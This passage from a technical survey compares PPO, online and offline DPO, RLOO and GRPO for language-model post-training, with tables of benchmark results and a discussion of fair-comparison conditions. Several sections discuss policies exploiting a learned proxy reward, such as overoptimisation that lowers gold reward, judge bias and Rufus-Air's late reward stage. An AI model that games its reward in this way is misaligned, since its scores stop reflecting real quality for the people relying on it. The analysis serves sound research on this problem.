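| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |

Even basic PPO beat iterative DPO on dialogue. On code, the result depended on the PPO settings: basic PPO did far worse than iterative DPO, and full PPO did far better. A study that tested only basic PPO would have concluded that iterative DPO was the better method for code.

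The code experiment also disadvantaged DPO. Tests checked each program, so neither method needed a learned reward model. But when none of the five sampled programs for a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. On the hardest problems, DPO therefore trained the policy to imitate programs it would rarely write, which Tang and colleagues later found improved the policy little. On a second benchmark, CodeContest, the offline pairs came entirely from the dataset, and the trained DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Meta's online DPO, which skipped prompts without a correct sample, later performed about as well as GRPO in mathematics.

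### PPO against offline DPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of five preference datasets, once with offline DPO and once with PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs. PPO's average score over six benchmark categories was higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7 points.

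The average hides large differences between categories. PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO scored slightly lower on average. The choice of data mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, offline DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

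Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on math problems. Training on fresh samples could explain this as well as the PPO algorithm itself, since an offline policy learns only from the reasoning in its dataset.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained three offline variants of DPO on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The best variant, scaled DPO, multiplies the loss by how strongly people preferred the chosen response. The PPO and REINFORCE runs used a reward model instead. REINFORCE sampled four responses per prompt and used a leave-one-out baseline, so it was in effect RLOO.

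| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary DPO, older dataset | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO, older reward model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

No DPO variant beat PPO or REINFORCE on any benchmark, though scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT-Bench. More surprisingly, REINFORCE led PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard, while PPO led the best DPO variant by less than 6. This paper's results therefore support REINFORCE, rather than PPO, as the best method.

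The reward model also had an advantage over DPO because, before training on the preference pairs, it was trained on people's separate ratings of how helpful each response was. The DPO runs on those pairs did not use the ratings.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The reward model and its data are the first things to check, because a better reward model can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In the last two rows of the NVIDIA table, whether PPO beats DPO depends on which human labels each method gets. With the newer reward model, PPO beat ordinary DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the older one, it scored 2.2 points below the same DPO model but still beat DPO trained on the older dataset.

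Prompts, samples and updates are hard to equalise between online DPO and PPO. Online DPO needs at least two responses to each prompt, while PPO needs only one. If both use the minimum, DPO generates twice as many responses from the same prompts, so matching the number of responses means giving PPO twice as many prompts. If DPO keeps only the best and worst of eight responses, the other six take time to generate but aren't used in the loss. Plotting results against both the number of generated responses and computing time avoids having to choose one measure. Wang and colleagues used 16 node-hours for DPO, 50 for PPO and 64 for REINFORCE.

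Tuning effort matters because a longer search finds better settings and also luckier runs. If every setting were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 6 runs would look about 1.3 points better than average, and the best of 75 about 2.4. Wang and colleagues searched 75 combinations of settings for PPO, which they found sensitive to those choices, 8 for REINFORCE and 6 for DPO. PPO still lost to REINFORCE despite the larger search, so unequal search can't explain that result. In Calandriello and colleagues' experiment, the reinforcement learning baseline was tuned less than the method it was compared with.

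Both methods should also update the reference policy in the same way, or both keep it fixed, because updating it lets the trained policy drift further from its starting point at the same $\beta$. A PPO run with a moving-average reference and a DPO run with a fixed one are constrained differently, regardless of their coefficients.

Even then, a single final score doesn't separate how far each policy has drifted from how much reward it gained for that drift. Plotting gold reward against KL for the whole run shows both. Ackermann and colleagues interpolated each run's gold reward onto a common grid of KL values, then computed confidence intervals across three seeds at each value. They stopped their DPO runs early because longer training made the policies worse, so a comparison at PPO's final update would mostly have reflected a poor choice of stopping point for DPO. It is also useful to compare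 the peak gold reward on each curve, because KL is a poor measure for comparing policies trained with different optimisers.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest gold reward hides any later decline from overoptimisation and may favour whichever method saved more checkpoints. Both methods should use the same selection rule, preferably one that a developer without the gold judge could follow. The comparison can also depend on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training improved AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on mathematics and on following checkable instructions.

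Finally, the gold measure shouldn't share the proxy's biases. Wang and colleagues compared their reward model with one from Skywork whose training data apparently included GPT-4 judgements. The two scored within about 2 points on test sets with human labels, but Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on sets labelled by GPT-4. A policy trained on such a proxy could score higher with a GPT-4 judge without being better by human judgement, and an optimiser that exploits the proxy more thoroughly would gain more from this bias.

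### Equal proxy reward, different gold reward

Two optimisers can reach the same proxy reward with different policies, as the earlier example with three responses shows. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and their gold rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

Let each response have its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. A plain policy gradient, the starting point for PPO, changes response $i$'s score in proportion to

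$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average proxy reward. Early in training, online DPO with hard labels and random on-policy pairs changes it in proportion to

$$p_i\,\big(P(\text{a worse response}) - P(\text{a better response})\big)$$

where the two probabilities refer to the other response in the pair, as the proxy ranks it. For A, B and C, the first formula gives −0.35, 0.12 and 0.23, while the second gives −0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. The policy gradient pushes hardest towards C because the proxy's lead for C is large. Hard labels ignore the size of that lead and push hardest towards B, which appears in more of the winning pairs.

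Following each rule until the average proxy reward reaches 2.0, with no KL penalty for the policy gradient and a small $\beta$ for DPO, gives these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Policy gradient | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Online DPO, hard labels | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 0.10 |

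DPO has the higher gold reward here despite drifting further, but this isn't a general advantage. If C deserved its score, the two policies would be equally good, and the policy gradient would have reached the same reward with less drift. Comparing policies at the same proxy reward and drift doesn't show which is better either. Policies with probabilities (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and (0.56, 0.16, 0.28) both have a proxy reward of 2.0 and a drift of about 0.21 nats, but their gold rewards are 1.60 and 0.88.

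A slow optimiser can look safe because it hasn't gone far. In the version of the example where C started at 1%, gold reward rose from 1.48 to 1.56 and then fell to 0.95 as regularisation weakened. Suppose two methods follow this curve, but the slower one only reaches the peak in the time available. It will finish at 1.56 and the faster one at 0.95, although stopping the faster one sooner would have given the same policy. If the proxy is good enough that the curve is still rising, the slower method will look less capable instead. For example, Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs with old samples had lower final win rates but lay on roughly the same curve.

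### Why a GRPO or RLOO result isn't a PPO result

PPO's distinctive part is its value model, or critic. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO that drops both the critic and generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which uses the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for each token.

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 before the first and second steps of a three-step solution, but only 0.1 after the second step introduces an error. The final reward is 0. GAE has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ and no discounting, each step's advantage is the change in the prediction, which gives 0, −0.5 and −0.1, so the step with the error gets most of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the step, which gives −0.6, −0.6 and −0.1. With RLOO, if the other responses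 to the prompt averaged a reward of 0.6, every token gets −0.6, including those in the correct first step. A sequence-level DPO loss likewise applies one weight to the whole response.

Assigning credit to tokens helps only if the critic's predictions are good. Wang and colleagues suspect that bias and instability in the critic held back their PPO. That would explain why REINFORCE raised the proxy reward so much more with the same reward model.

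GRPO differs from RLOO in turn, because its usual form divides each advantage by the standard deviation within the group. If $k$ of $G$ responses succeed, each success then has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

whatever the size of the reward gap. In Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Rufus-Air*, an account of how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model, this became a problem when training the model to search the web. A lone success among 16 responses gets +3.75 whether it beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1, so small grading errors count as much as real solutions. In a paired test, removing the division raised the pass rate on held-out questions at every evaluation. Hard-label DPO discards the size of the gap too, so in this respect GRPO is closer to DPO than to PPO. PPO's normalisation covers the whole batch and leaves large gaps larger than small ones.

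A tie between online DPO and GRPO, such as Meta's, therefore doesn't show how online DPO would perform against PPO, and NVIDIA's comparison with RLOO doesn't either.

### A direct test from 2026

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, ran three online preference losses and four reinforcement learning methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All seven methods used a learned reward model. One of the reinforcement learning methods, DAPO, resembles GRPO without the KL penalty. The authors were promoting a new method that mixes offline human labels with the policy's own implicit reward, so they had no obvious reason to favour PPO over online DPO or the reverse, which is unusual in this literature.

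GPT-5.2 compared each policy with its starting checkpoint. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% ± 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% ± 0.5 | 74.6% |
| Online SimPO | 81.2% ± 1.1 | 74.0% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% ± 1.2 | 70.6% |
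| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 73.3% |
| DAPO | 82.8% ± 1.0 | 68.5% |

Neither family was consistently better. The ranking within each family also differed between the two datasets. For example, RLOO ranked first among the reinforcement learning methods on the dialogues but third of four on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO did surprisingly well on the dialogues, perhaps because it learned from human labels while the online methods learned from a proxy.

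He and colleagues then varied each method's regularisation and plotted reward against drift. The two families' curves were nearly indistinguishable. This is the closest so far to the comparison that the 2024 papers lacked, but with three seeds and this much variation, it could easily miss a true difference of several points between PPO and online DPO. It also covers only one model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms changed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

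Low agreement between a policy's implicit rewards and human labels doesn't establish that the policy is exploiting the proxy, because a policy can rank other models' responses badly and still write good ones. He and colleagues found that, as drift grew, their online policies' implicit rewards agreed with held-out human labels less than half the time, and they take this as a sign of exploitation. But Tang and colleagues' online policies also fell just below 50% agreement on the original pairs while writing better responses than the offline policies.

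### The experiments side by side

The table applies these conditions to the main experiments that compare online with offline training, or one online method with another.

| Experiment | Compared | Held equal | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue and safety | PPO, iterative DPO | base model, prompts | PPO more helpful, equally safe | drift, long gaps between refreshes |
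| Xu and colleagues, code | PPO, iterative DPO | tests as true reward | PPO ahead at every size | some DPO winners came from the dataset |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, offline DPO | base model, preference pairs | PPO ahead by 0.7 points | samples, labels and loss all differ |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO, REINFORCE, offline DPO | base model, prompts | REINFORCE far ahead | reward model learned from extra ratings |
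| Guo and colleagues | online DPO, reinforcement learning | labelling model | people preferred online DPO | the baseline used an imitation of the labeller |
| Calandriello and colleagues | online IPO, policy gradient | starting model, prompts | IPO won 79% | very unequal search |
| Tang and colleagues | online IPO, offline IPO | loss, original pairs | online ahead at equal drift | proxy closely related to the gold judge |
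| Swamy and colleagues | DPO on new and old responses | loss, human labels | new responses 10 to 12 points ahead | new pairs differed more in quality |
| Singhal and colleagues | online DPO, PPO | frozen proxy | DPO ahead on all four tasks | PPO's tuning, drift |
| Sun and colleagues | backward-KL loss, RLOO | judge, samples per prompt | level with a learned judge | some RLOO runs collapsed |
| Peng and colleagues | online DPO, offline DPO | proxy | online ahead | eight samples against four |
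| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | online DPO, GRPO | proxy, prompts | winner depended on the judge | drift, one checkpoint per run |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | online DPO, PPO, RLOO | frozen proxy, number of samples | DPO coped best with old samples | mostly short summaries |
| He and colleagues | three preference losses, four RL methods | proxy | curves overlap | wide variation between seeds |

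Only Singhal et al., Noukhovitch et al. and He et al. compare online DPO and PPO using the same learned reward model and samples generated during training. Singhal et al. found that DPO did better, Noukhovitch et al. found that it did better when the samples were old, and He et al. found no clear difference.

### How much the online loss matters

One argument that the choice of loss hardly matters starts from the earlier derivations, which showed that some online preference losses make the same update as RLOO, or nearly the same, on fresh samples. If the updates are this similar, large differences in results should come from something else, and they usually do. In NVIDIA's runs, changing the judge mattered far more than changing the loss, and Swamy and colleagues improved their results by using new responses with the same loss. On this reading, the gains attributed to PPO in the 2024 papers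 came from fresh samples and a reward model.

The algebra doesn't cover PPO's critic, though, and the best argument for PPO is that a good critic could single out the faulty part of a long response. If one wrong line breaks a 1,000-token program, a method with a single weight per response also discourages the 990 or so tokens that were fine. These mistakes average out over many samples, but the noise slows learning. Xu and colleagues' results fit this argument, since PPO more than doubled the fine-tuned model's score on competition problems. But they didn't compare PPO with a method trained on fresh on-policy pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of token-level credit from that of better samples. GRPO's success in mathematics without a critic shows at least that token-level credit isn't essential there.

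Another serious argument for paired losses is that they train more reliably. Wang and colleagues had to search more widely for PPO settings and chose checkpoints after only 26 updates in its first round and 40 in its second. In NVIDIA's runs, the backward-KL loss stayed stable while several RLOO runs crashed. Online DPO also learned from samples too old for PPO. But not every paired loss is stable. In He and colleagues' dialogue runs, online DPO's reward varied slightly more across seeds than PPO's (standard deviations of 1.75 and 1.51), and only IPO was much steadier, at 0.17. Online DPO also had sudden breakdowns in Meta's runs.

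The evidence favours the first reading on the quality a policy can reach at a given drift, and the second on how much tuning and care that takes. A developer with a well-tuned PPO set-up has little reason to expect better responses from switching to online DPO. One starting from scratch might reasonably choose online DPO because it has fewer ways to fail.

### What recent training reports choose

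Developers now use both kinds of method, sometimes in the same model. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models of 3 to 14 billion parameters trained with online DPO after fine-tuning. The loss weights both possible labels by a pairwise reward model's win probabilities, which are first adjusted to improve their calibration. Any response that loops endlessly loses automatically, which protects against a fault the reward model might miss. The researchers report that online training improved alignment with human preferences significantly over both fine-tuning and offline variants. For their reasoning models, they first used GRPO on mathematics, code and tasks graded against written criteria, then online DPO to improve conversation. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar online DPO stage, also with weighted labels.

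Amazon chose GRPO for the last stage of Rufus-Air, with an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the proxy. Chang and colleagues say they preferred on-policy reinforcement learning to an offline method such as DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses. That is a good reason to train online, but online DPO also applies the reward to the policy's own responses.

They put this stage last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a test or a known answer, and a late stage leaves less time to exploit it. They also lowered the reward of overlong responses. Two prompt sets still caused problems. An unfiltered set of Anthropic's dialogue prompts damaged coding and instruction following. With a more varied set, the reward rose only slowly, scientific reasoning got worse, and the reward model was unreliable on prompts with complex constraints. The final run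 used 75,815 filtered dialogue prompts. It raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing, while the other benchmarks they monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points.
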